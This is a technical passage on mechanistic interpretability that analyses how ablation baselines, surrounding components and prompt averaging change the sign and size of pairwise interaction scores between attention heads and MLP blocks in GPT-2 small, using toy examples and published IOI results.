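Suppose the score is the product f = ab, as in the gating example, where component i sets a and component j sets b. With baselines a₀ and b₀, the interaction score is (a − a₀)(b − b₀). The table compares two baselines for a prompt where a and b are both 1.

| Component i | Component j | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
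| intact | ablated | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| ablated | intact | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Interaction score | | +1 | −0.5 |

The network multiplies the same two numbers in both columns. The sign changes because the second baseline is above i's intact value and below j's. If it were above both or below both, the score would be positive.

We can detect this reversal from the single damages. Ablating i alone causes damage Di = (a − a₀)b, and ablating j alone causes damage Dj = a(b − b₀), so the interaction score equals DiDj/(ab). When the intact score is positive, the interaction score is negative only if one ablation lowers the score and the other raises it. Under mean ablation this will happen on many prompts, because a component is above its own average on some prompts and below it on others. A product can therefore give interaction scores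 of both signs across a dataset even when the mechanism stays the same.

The sign can also reverse when both ablations do damage under every baseline. Suppose two components each write 2, and a later part of the network passes their sum through the same S-shaped curve that turns logit differences into probabilities.

| Baseline for each component | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact | Interaction score |
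|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.00 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.000 | +0.74 |

A baseline of zero removes evidence for "Mary", whereas a negative baseline adds evidence for "John", as an activation from a prompt about John might. The components look like substitutes when the ablations only remove evidence, and like complements when the ablations add enough evidence for "John". The single damages are positive in every row here, so they can't be used to detect the change of sign.

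### Replacing both components from one prompt

Resample ablation of two components requires choosing whether to draw both replacements from the same prompt. Suppose the score is again ab, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 on the prompt under test, and there are four equally likely replacement prompts. Both components write 0 on one of these prompts, 1 on two, and 2 on the last, so each component averages 1. The table gives the average score for each run.

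| Run | Mean ablation | Both from one prompt | Each from its own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only i intact | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only j intact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither intact | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Interaction score | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Only the joint ablation differs. When both values come from one prompt they rise and fall together, so their average product is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5, while the product of their averages is 1. The difference, 0.5, is their covariance. Write μa and μb for the averages. For a product, resampling both components from one prompt gives an average interaction score of

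(a − μa)(b − μb) + Cov(a, b)

The first term is the score under mean ablation. Drawing the two replacements from different, unrelated prompts removes the second term.

Resampling both components from one replacement prompt leaves their outputs consistent with each other, but they reflect the wrong sentence. If each component is resampled from a different prompt, the outputs carry no information about the original sentence or about each other. In an extreme case, both components write +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest, always with matching signs, and the network uses only their product, which is always 1. Resampling one component lowers the average product to 0. Resampling both from one prompt keeps it at 1, so the interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2. Resampling them from separate prompts lowers it to 0, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

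This effect can reverse the sign for a single prompt without reversing the sign of the dataset average. If the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the replacements, the first term also averages to the covariance. The average score of a product is then Cov(a, b) under mean ablation and 2 Cov(a, b) under joint resampling, so the sign is the same. The average can change sign when the tested and replacement prompts differ systematically, as they do by design in many experiments. In IOI work, for example, the tested sentences repeat a name and the replacements often don't.

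Mean ablation introduces a small version of the same term when the means come from few prompts. If the same n prompts supply both means, the expected score of a product includes Cov(a, b)/n. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per sentence template for their IOI means. With a covariance of 0.5, seven prompts would shift the expected score by about 0.07. Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit kept a steadily larger share of the logit difference as more prompts went into the mean. They measured whole circuits rather than pairs, but the result shows that the mean-ablation baseline depends on the number of prompts averaged.

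Replacing components with their mean outputs can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose two components both write 1 on half of all prompts and both write 0 on the rest, and we test a prompt where both write 1. Their sum, x, goes to either the AND unit or the OR unit from Chen and colleagues' toy transformer. The AND unit computes ReLU(x − 1), while the OR unit's output rises to 1 and then stays flat.

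| Baseline | Score with the AND unit | Score with the OR unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Both from one other prompt | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each from its own prompt | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Mean ablation makes each component write 0.5, which neither does on a real prompt. Ablating one component lowers the sum from 2 to 1.5, and ablating both lowers it to 1. Over this range the AND unit's output falls linearly and the OR unit's output stays constant, so both give a score of zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid mean ablation in their IOI experiments for a related reason, which is that no input produces the mean activation.

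### The interaction as averaged curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an identity that explains why the replacement value matters so much. It concerns INT, the interaction between one component, M, and everything that bypasses it. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream arriving from earlier layers plus the output of the other heads in the same layer. The identity is

INT = δM⊤ H̄ δB

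Here δM is the difference between the component's original and replacement outputs, and δB is the same difference for the bypass. Ψ maps the residual stream at that point to the final score. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB. H̄ is Ψ's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over this parallelogram. The Hessian describes how the slope in one direction changes with movement in another.

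The proof integrates twice. Let g(s, t) be the score after moving a fraction s of the way along δM and a fraction t along δB, starting from the corner where both are replaced. INT is then g(1,1) − g(0,1) − g(1,0) + g(0,0). The first two terms equal the integral of g's slope in s along one side of the parallelogram, and the last two equal minus the same integral along the opposite side. At each s, the difference between the two slopes is the integral over t of the mixed second derivative of g, which is δM⊤∇²Ψ δB. INT is therefore the integral of this derivative over s and t.

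In the product example, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the identity gives a score of (a − a₀)(b − b₀). In the S-shaped example, moving the baseline from 0 to −4 includes more of the upward-bending part of the curve in the average, which changes the score from negative to positive.

The identity also limits how large the interaction can be:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ ‖δB‖ max‖∇²Ψ‖

The size of the interaction is at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance the bypass moves, and the strongest curvature in the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if either the component or the bypass doesn't move, or if their effects add throughout the parallelogram. The bound doesn't determine the interaction's sign. The proof requires Ψ to be smooth, which holds for the softmax, GELU and LayerNorm functions in GPT-2 but not for a ReLU, because it has a sharp corner.

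The same argument applies to two heads in the same layer, since neither receives the other's output as input. Their interaction score is δi⊤ H̄ δj, where H̄ is the average Hessian over the parallelogram with sides δi and δj.

If j comes after i, the four runs no longer form a parallelogram, because "intact" means that j computes freely, and its output may change when i is ablated. Let r be the rest of the residual stream at the point where j writes, and h the output of j, both with i intact. Let r′ and h′ be the same quantities with i ablated, and let b be the baseline for j. Adding and subtracting Ψ(r′ + h) splits the score into two parts:

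Δij = (h − b)⊤ H̄ (r − r′) + [Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)]

The first term is the averaged curvature again, over a parallelogram with sides h − b and r − r′. The second is the effect of j's response to the ablation of i. Even with no curvature after j, this second term is positive in a pure chain, where j stops writing the answer when i is ablated, and negative when j is a backup that starts writing it.

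The baseline for j appears only in the first term, and changing it hardly affects the score if the network after j is close to linear. The baseline for i affects both terms because it changes the input to j. If i writes nothing, a backup that responds to a missing name has a clear trigger, but under resample ablation i still writes a name, although the wrong one. This might partly explain why several Backup Name Movers barely responded in the resample experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation, but they also measured the heads' effects differently.

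### Evidence on distance and replacement prompts

To test the role of distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six IOI heads with different functions and moved each head's replacement in steps from the head's original activation to its activation on the other prompt. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, whether its sign was negative, as for head 9.9, or positive, as for head 8.6. The identity implies a proportional increase if the average curvature stays about the same over that distance, because only one side of the parallelogram is growing. For a pair of heads in the same layer, halving both replacement distances should divide the score by about four.

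The experiment followed only one straight line for each head, from the original prompt towards a prompt with different names. The zero vector and the dataset mean generally lie in other directions, where the curvature could have the opposite sign.

They also ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small twice, by noising and by denoising. A head's two scores differ by exactly INT. The rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it changed all the names and repeated none.

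This is good evidence that the replacement prompt matters, because the model and task stay the same. Comparisons across tasks also suggest that it matters, but they are weaker evidence because the task changes too. The correlation was 0.996 for a test of singular and plural verbs, in which the prompts differ by one word, and 0.513 for choosing a plausible later year.

A high correlation doesn't make the name swap the better choice. Noising ranks all four Induction heads outside the top 26 when the names are swapped, but it ranks one of them, head 5.5, second when all the names change. The name swap, which is the closer prompt, reduces the interactions partly because these heads have little effect under it. These results concern interactions between a single head and the rest of the model. They show that the choice of prompt changes the size of many interactions, but not how many pairs change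 sign.

### Activations the network never produces

Every ablation gives later components a combination of inputs that the network wouldn't normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when each replacement value is ordinary by itself. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough such mixtures, the same thing happens for any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

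In an interaction test, the two coordinates could be the outputs of i and j. Resampling only one component combines outputs from two different prompts, while resampling both from the same prompt keeps the two outputs matched to each other. If the mismatch adds 0.3 to each single damage, on top of any loss of information, the interaction score rises by 0.6, and two components with no other interaction would look like complements. With zeros or separate replacement prompts, the joint run can be abnormal too, and any extra damage there lowers the score, towards substitutes.

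In a real network the other components still process the original prompt, so the joint run still mixes activations from two prompts. One result suggests that such a mixture can do more damage than complete replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with activations from one other prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75, and did more damage than the full ablation on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Conflict between the two prompts may be the cause, but the heads outside the circuit may simply push the output toward the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

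Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use or changes behaviour in ways that don't show up on the test prompts. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim, so they don't reject a result just because a departure is present. They found departures with three common methods, none of which was ablating a pair of heads.

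Joint zero ablation can activate a pathway that natural inputs never activate. Suppose components i and j write values a and b, which are always between 1 and 3 unless ablated. The score is a + b minus 5 times the output of a later neuron, which computes ReLU(1 − a − b). The sum a + b is at least 2 on natural inputs and at least 1 when one component is set to zero, so the neuron outputs zero in both cases. Setting both components to zero makes the neuron output 1, which lowers the score by an extra 5. The interaction score is therefore −5, which looks like strong backup, although the components' effects just add on every input the network could receive. Mean or resample ablation would give an interaction score of zero, because neither would ever activate the neuron.

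Zhang and Nanda found what may be a real case of an abnormal input reversing the sign of a single head's effect. They corrupted IOI prompts either by exchanging one name for the other or by adding random noise to the vector for the repeated name, then restored heads one at a time. Duplicate Token head 0.10 normally helps performance, but under noise it appeared to harm it, clearly by probability and KL divergence and less clearly by logit difference. It did not appear harmful under the name exchange. Under noise, the head mostly stopped attending from the second "John" to the first, which fits their view that noise had broken its usual behaviour. If an interaction score is a product of component effects, reversing the sign of one effect would also reverse the sign of the score.

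Researchers can check for unusual activations directly with the software described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which measures how far a patched activation lies from the normal ones, allowing for how much they usually vary in each direction. The software labels distant activations harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. The distance is useful for pairs if it is measured for both components together, since +1 and −1 may each be normal even if the combination never occurs. The labels are less useful because ablating two true backups would also produce a large joint effect, so such an effect isn't evidence of a hidden pathway.

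### Choosing the least damaging baseline

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that asking whether an internal activation is "off-distribution" is not very useful. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly any replacement creates a combination the model has never encountered. They instead distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is damage from false information in the replacement value, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or leave it with contradictory signals.

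To reduce spoofing, "Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI, this optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from the same task and 33.0% as much as the mean. The paper attributes the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than their replacements do.

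If most of the damage from a single zero ablation is spoofing, an interaction score under zero ablation may mainly show how two pieces of false information combine. (Their damages are KL divergences, so the alignment of the two effects would matter too.)

Li and Janson note that the best constants in optimal ablation depend on which set of components is ablated, so the best value for i alone may not be the best when j is ablated too. In the earlier example, two components always write +1 together or −1 together. If damage is the squared error in their product, the best constant for ablating either one alone is 0, which gives an error of 1. When both are ablated, setting each to 1 reproduces the correct product on every prompt, so the error is 0. The excess damage is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the interaction score is +2. Reusing the zeros from the single tests would give a joint error of 1 and a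 score of +1.

Optimising the constants again for the joint run, instead of reusing those from the single ablations, can only reduce the joint damage and so raise the interaction score. This could turn a negative score positive. A researcher could keep the four runs comparable by fixing one constant per component across all of them, but those constants might not be the best for each run.

The optimised constants may also activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think such dormant mechanisms are unlikely to be common on complex tasks, because keeping them would waste capacity. Evidence of self-repair makes this less reassuring for interaction tests, which are often used to find such backups.

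### How often signs flip

No published study seems to have measured how often pairwise interaction scores change sign when the baseline changes. The closest is a small comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who tested GPT-2 small's first four MLP blocks with mean ablation and then repeated the tests with resample ablation. They used 1,000 prompt pairs from the later-year task, and the first year in each replacement prompt ended in 01. The table gives interaction scores rather than the paper's excess damages.

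| Pair of MLP blocks | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

None of the six scores changes sign, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The sizes are less stable, with the score for blocks 2 and 3 shrinking by about a third and the score for blocks 1 and 3 growing by almost half. Five of the six scores are higher under resampling. Drawing both replacements from the same prompt could explain this if it adds a positive term, but the shifts are small and could have other causes.

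This was a mild test because both baselines came from the same set of year-01 prompts, so they differ from each other much less than either differs from a vector of zeros. The six pairs are also not independent, since they are drawn from only four components. Even if they were independent, finding no reversals among six would be compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 39%.

Zero ablation seems the most likely to give signs that differ from those of other baselines. Li and Janson compared how different baselines rank single components. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from prompts that changed only the names, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resampling within the task. Comparing zero ablation with other baselines on pairs of components would need only the usual four runs, repeated for each baseline on the same prompts.

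## How the sign depends on the other components and the prompts

Even with a fixed metric and ablation baseline, the sign of an interaction score can depend on which other components are intact. For example, an invented network with three components scores 1 if at least two are intact and 0 otherwise. The table shows the four runs for components i and j, both with the third component intact and with it ablated.

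| Run | Third component intact | Third component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 |
| Only i intact | 1 | 0 |
| Only j intact | 1 | 0 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction score | −1 | +1 |

With the third component intact, the network needs only one of i and j, so they are substitutes and their score is −1. With it ablated, the network needs both, so they are complements and their score is 1. Restoring the third component therefore changes the pair's score by −1 − 1 = −2, and this change is the three-way interaction.

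The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices weight these two contexts equally, so both equal 0. A pair that never interacts also gets 0, so an average of zero can mean either independence or cancellation. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) reports that the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair in a majority function, although such functions consist entirely of interactions. The paper's own index gives each pair in the three-component example +1/3, because it gives twice as much weight to the context in which the third component is ablated.

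With more components, testing both extremes can also miss an interaction. Suppose a network needs any three of its five components. A pair scores 0 when the other three are all intact, −1 when two are, +1 when one is and 0 when none are. The full-model test, the fully ablated test and both averages give zero, and the interaction appears only in the contexts in between.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quick check that compares the effect of ablating a set of heads together with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. This check has the same ambiguity because, as they note, a match means either that the heads don't interact or that their interactions cancel.

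### What each choice of context can detect

Which relationships are easiest to detect depends on the context. The table compares the majority network with a network that needs all three components and another that needs only one.

| What the network needs | Pair's score, third intact | Pair's score, third ablated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Any two | −1 | +1 | 0 |
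| Any one | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Testing a pair of components in the otherwise intact model shows what the model loses without both. This detects dependence between components in a chain, because the rest of the chain still works. It can miss redundancy, because a third component that does the same job can compensate for the loss of the pair.

The Name Movers in the IOI circuit seem to be an example. In the runs by Gong and colleagues, ablating all three caused damage of 0.28, close to the 0.30 sum of their single damages, so the three heads look nearly independent while their backups are intact. The joint damage greatly exceeded the sum when the researchers also ablated the eight backups. Ablating a random set of eleven heads was roughly additive, so ablating many heads doesn't automatically produce such an excess.

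Near the fully ablated model, no third copy hides the redundancy between two others, but a long chain looks inactive because its other components are ablated. The noising and denoising rankings by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show both hidden redundancy and seemingly inactive chains for single heads in GPT-2 small. Noising a head leaves the rest of the model in the original setting, while denoising a head leaves the rest in the corrupted one.

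The nine Previous Token, Induction and Duplicate Token heads all ranked in the top 26 in the original setting, but only head 5.5 ranked that high in the corrupted one. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers ranked between 15th and 128th in the original setting and between 4th and 12th in the corrupted one. The contribution of Name Mover 9.6 changed sign, from −0.47 in the original setting to +1.09 in the corrupted one.

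The two rankings can differ even more in larger models. Their correlation on IOI was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. By contrast, Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied small transformers that researchers compile from programs to test interpretability methods, and in 99 of 129 they found no component that interacted measurably with the rest of the model. A method that works on these benchmarks may never have been tested on a component whose effect depends on context.

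For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, an interaction score averaged over all contexts mostly describes a badly damaged network, which may no longer be able to do the task. Nearly all the contexts in the Banzhaf average leave between 53 and 89 of the other 142 heads intact, and the Shapley index gives only 1/143 of its weight to the context where all 142 are intact.

### The IOI circuit against the rest of the model

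Vaidyanathan and colleagues also applied the four-run test to two large groups, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the 118 heads outside it. The table gives the change in logit difference from the intact model.

| Circuit heads | Other heads | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0 |
| intact | ablated | −1.44 |
| ablated | intact | −4.75 |
| ablated | ablated | −3.68 |

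The 118 other heads help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and hurt by 1.08 when it is ablated, so the interaction score is 1.44 + 1.08 = +2.52 (an excess damage of −2.52). Because the other heads switch from helping to hurting, no increasing transformation of these four averages could make the score negative.

Without the circuit, the other heads push the model toward the wrong name. The positive sign therefore doesn't mean that the two groups form an AND gate, in which the other heads would contribute nothing without the circuit. The figures are net effects of the whole group of 118 heads, so they don't show that every head behaves this way. The result also varies between prompts. On 140 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating everything did at least as much damage as ablating the circuit alone.

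A researcher who tested the other heads only with the circuit intact would call them helpful, and one who tested them only with the circuit ablated would call them harmful. Scores from pair tests within the circuit can also differ, even in sign, depending on whether the other heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues tested the Previous Token heads with the 118 other heads ablated, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues left those heads intact in their pair tests.

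### The three-way XOR theorem

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that one signed number per pair can't separate unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Their proof uses a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Ablating an input replaces it with a random 0 or 1.

If even one input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is 1/2. If all three are intact, the output is the correct value y. The score for any pair is therefore

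- third input ablated: 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0
- third input intact: y − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = y − 1/2, which is +1/2 or −1/2

The theorem covers two families of indices. "Faithful" indices, including Shapley-Taylor, return zero for every pair. "Projective" indices, including the Shapley interaction index, average the two contexts and return +1/4 when y is 1 and −1/4 when y is 0.

The zeros depend on the index also including triples. Tsai and colleagues list efficiency among the properties of the Shapley-Taylor index, which means that its values must add up to the difference between the fully intact and fully ablated scores, here ±1/2. If the index stops at pairs, the three pairs split this difference equally and get ±1/6 each. If it includes triples, the pairs get zero and the triple gets the whole ±1/2, so a reader who looks only at the pairs will miss the interaction.

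The projective indices change sign because of the metric. The proof applies them to the raw output, which should be low when the right answer is 0. If we instead score the function by minus its average squared error, the score is 0 with all three inputs intact and −1/2 otherwise. A pair then scores +1/2 with the third input intact and 0 with it ablated, whatever the value of y. The Shapley interaction index is therefore always +1/4, and its positive sign correctly indicates that the inputs are complements. Aghilar and colleagues use squared error for their own decomposition, but the raw output for the indices they compare it with.

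They also write that the theorem is an exact result about this function, not a universal impossibility. The same problem arises when all of a function's interactions involve at least three inputs, and other cases need their own analysis. The majority network supports their broader claim more strongly, because the average is still zero even though its pairs interact in both contexts and its metric already measures correctness.

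### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each component in place of a single score. Let L(C) be the loss when the components in C are intact. The gain from component i in context C is L(C) − L(C∪{i}), the amount by which restoring i lowers the loss. Let πi be the gain when no other component under study is intact. Then

- unique contribution: Ui = the smallest gain in any context
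- redundant contribution: Ri = πi − Ui
- synergistic contribution: Si = the largest gain in any context − πi

U, R and S add up to the largest gain. In the XOR example, each input has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

For pairs, they compute the interaction score in every context. The synergy Sij is the highest positive score, or zero if no score is positive. The redundancy Rij is the size of the most negative score, or zero if no score is negative. A pair can therefore have both synergy and redundancy, which a single average can't show. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) divides causal effects into the same three parts using a different method, Möbius inversion, which calculates what each combination adds beyond its smaller subsets.

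Applying the formulas to the three small networks shows what they can distinguish.

| What the network needs | Ui | Ri | Si | Rij | Sij |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A network that needs all three of its components and one that needs any two have the same single-component values, even though deleting one component breaks only the first. The redundancy in the second network appears only when another component is intact, but Ri measures redundancy from the empty context. Neither one signed number nor three numbers per component is therefore enough, although the pair values do distinguish the two networks.

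### What the decomposition found in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit: three Name Movers, four S-Inhibition heads, and one Induction, one Duplicate Token and one Previous Token head. They ran all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations with mean ablation, using 30 prompts for each of five random seeds, so they tested every pair in 256 contexts. The table gives averages for some of the groups.

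| Pairs | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two Name Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and Name Mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The result for Induction and S-Inhibition heads agrees with that of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found positive scores for the same four pairs in the otherwise intact model, averaging +0.25. The new result also shows that the sign hardly ever reverses in the contexts tested. The redundancy between the Duplicate Token and Induction heads is plausible, since both register where the repeated name first appeared. The Induction and Name Mover pairs are the clearest case of context dependence, with synergy and redundancy almost equal.

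The paper's summary of these results is less reliable. It describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but synergy exceeds redundancy for both the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition heads. It also claims to separate redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs, although none of the ten heads is a Backup Name Mover. It names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. That can't be the maximum if the four Induction and S-Inhibition pairs average 0.380.

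A further analysis of 26 heads gives an average score of −0.877 for pairs of S-Inhibition and Negative Name Mover heads, which the paper labels redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same sign, but their measurements pointed to dependence rather than redundancy. Taking the extremes over contexts doesn't fix the problem that harmful components cause for these labels.

### Whether the coalitions list intact or ablated heads

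The paper is ambiguous about whether a coalition lists the intact heads or the ablated ones. In its loss formula and its description of the experiment, heads outside the coalition get their mean output, so the coalition lists the intact heads. But the paper also says that πi equals the score from ordinary activation patching of one head under mean ablation, which suggests that nothing is ablated when the coalition is empty.

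The reported values suggest that coalitions list intact heads rather than ablated ones. If coalitions listed ablated heads, πi would compare the intact model with a model missing only head i, and studying more heads wouldn't change it. Yet when the analysis grows from 10 heads to 26, πi falls from 0.467 to 0.017 for head 8.6 and from −0.052 to −0.525 for head 9.9, far more than the variation of about 0.03 between seeds in the ten-head analysis. If coalitions list intact heads, a change is expected, because the empty coalition now has 26 heads ablated instead of 10. This seems to settle the question, unless the procedure changed between the two analyses in a way the paper doesn't describe.

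The pair labels are the same on either reading. Exchanging "intact" and "ablated" swaps the run with both heads intact with the run with both ablated, and swaps the two single ablations, so the interaction score stays the same. The labels for single heads change, however. Name Mover 9.6 has a unique contribution of −1.214. On the intact reading, restoring it lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in its worst context. On the other reading, restoring it would raise the logit difference by at most 1.214.

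The intact reading also weakens the paper's main finding about GPT-2, that activation patching almost misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 because their πi is small or negative. The paper measured πi by restoring one head while the other nine were ablated, whereas the usual test ablates one head in a working model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the usual test with resample ablation, ablating head 4.11 lowered the logit difference by 0.45, the seventh-largest drop among the 144 heads.

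### The cost of taking extremes

Choosing the highest and lowest scores over many contexts also selects for measurement error. Suppose two heads never interact, and each of the 256 scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.14 on average and the lowest about −0.14, so the pair will seem to have both synergy and redundancy. Taking the extremes within each seed and then averaging them across seeds doesn't remove this bias.

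Errors in real data aren't independent, because the contexts share prompts. The redundancy of 0.000 for Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition heads suggests that noise was small in the ten-head analysis, although the paper mentions a detection threshold that may have set small values to zero. Aghilar and colleagues also prove that if every loss is accurate to within ε, then Ui is accurate to within 2ε, and Ri and Si to within 4ε. This bound requires testing every context.

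With 26 heads, each pair has almost 17 million contexts, and the results suggest that the analysis covered only some of them. The average synergy between S-Inhibition heads was 0.200 in the ten-head analysis but 0.148 in the larger one. The larger set of contexts includes all the earlier ones, so on the same prompts the maximum synergy can't be lower unless some contexts were missed. Average redundancy for these pairs rose from 0.039 to 0.158, and the balance shifted from synergy to slight redundancy.

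Extremes also don't reflect how common a context is. If a pair scores +0.3 in 255 contexts and −0.4 in one, its synergy is 0.3 and its redundancy is 0.4, so the pair counts as redundant if we subtract one from the other, even though its average score is almost +0.3. A histogram of the 256 scores would show both the usual sign and the exception.

### Averaging over prompts

Averaging a score over prompts can hide interactions, just as averaging over contexts can. Suppose a network multiplies two components that each write +1 or −1 independently. The score under mean ablation is then +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, so the average is 0.

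A minority of prompts can also determine the sign of the average score. If a pair scores −0.1 on 90% of prompts and +1.5 on the other 10%, the average is −0.09 + 0.15 = +0.06. Someone reading only the average would call the components complements, although they are substitutes on 90% of prompts.

Averaging over prompts can even create an interaction that no individual prompt has, if the researcher applies a curved metric after averaging. Suppose that only component i matters on half the prompts and only component j matters on the other half. The relevant component raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. No prompt has an interaction, because on each prompt one of the two components has no effect.

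| Run | Average probability | Log of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Only i intact | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Only j intact | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Neither intact | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Interaction score | 0 | −1.02 |

Taking the logarithm on each prompt before averaging gives zero. The average score is then the average of the scores on individual prompts, so it can be non-zero only if some prompts have an interaction.

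In networks trained on the three-way XOR, the decomposition by Aghilar and colleagues gave values up to 411 times as large as the pair indices, probably because the indices cancelled when averaged over inputs. The theorem predicts a ratio of only about 2 on any one input, since the synergy is 1/2 and the projective indices have magnitude 1/4. But those indices are positive on half the inputs and negative on the rest, so averaging them would give almost zero. Their GPT-2 analysis could have the same problem, because it averages the logit difference over 30 prompts before looking for extremes over contexts.

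The IOI measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much real scores vary. Each average over 1,000 prompt pairs has a 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard deviation across pairs. The table gives the standard deviations worked out from these intervals for the interaction between the three Name Movers and four of the backup heads.

| Backup head | Average interaction score | Standard deviation across prompt pairs |
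|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.596 | 0.71 |
| 10.2 | −0.260 | 0.24 |
| 10.10 | +0.015 | 0.26 |
| 9.0 | −0.009 | 0.06 |

Heads 10.10 and 9.0 both have average scores close to zero, but 9.0 rarely interacts much with the Name Movers, while 10.10's scores vary across prompts as much as those of 10.2, the clearest backup. Sizeable positive and negative interactions must therefore be cancelling out in 10.10's average. Even 10.2 isn't a backup on every prompt. If its scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of them are positive. Some of this variation comes from the replacement prompts, which also differ from pair to pair.

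In a smaller study, the size of the interaction varied with the names in the prompt. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports relative interactions of 0.066 for a prompt about Sarah and Tom, 0.124 for Mary and John, and 0.327 for Alice and Bob, and finds no rule that predicts the sign. This is weak evidence about the effect of names alone, because there are only three prompts and the circuit under test could differ between them.

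Scoring each prompt separately needs no extra runs, because the four runs already produce an output for every prompt. The shares of positive and negative scores show whether an average near zero reflects independence or cancellation. If the signs are mixed, sorting the prompts by a known property, such as which name comes first, may show when the components act as substitutes and when as complements. A sign that varies with such a property is more informative about the mechanism than the overall average.

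## How to read the size of a score

An interaction score has the units of its metric, so a score of 0.3 in logits can't be compared with one of 0.3 in probability. When the model gives two names equal probability, 0.3 logits corresponds to about 7 percentage points, but at GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI sentences, it corresponds to only 0.7.

Even within one metric, a large score may only mean that both components matter a lot. When two components multiply, the score equals the product of their single damages divided by the intact score. Doubling both damages therefore quadruples the score, although the mechanism is the same. (A replacement value further from the intact activation also tends to give a larger score.)

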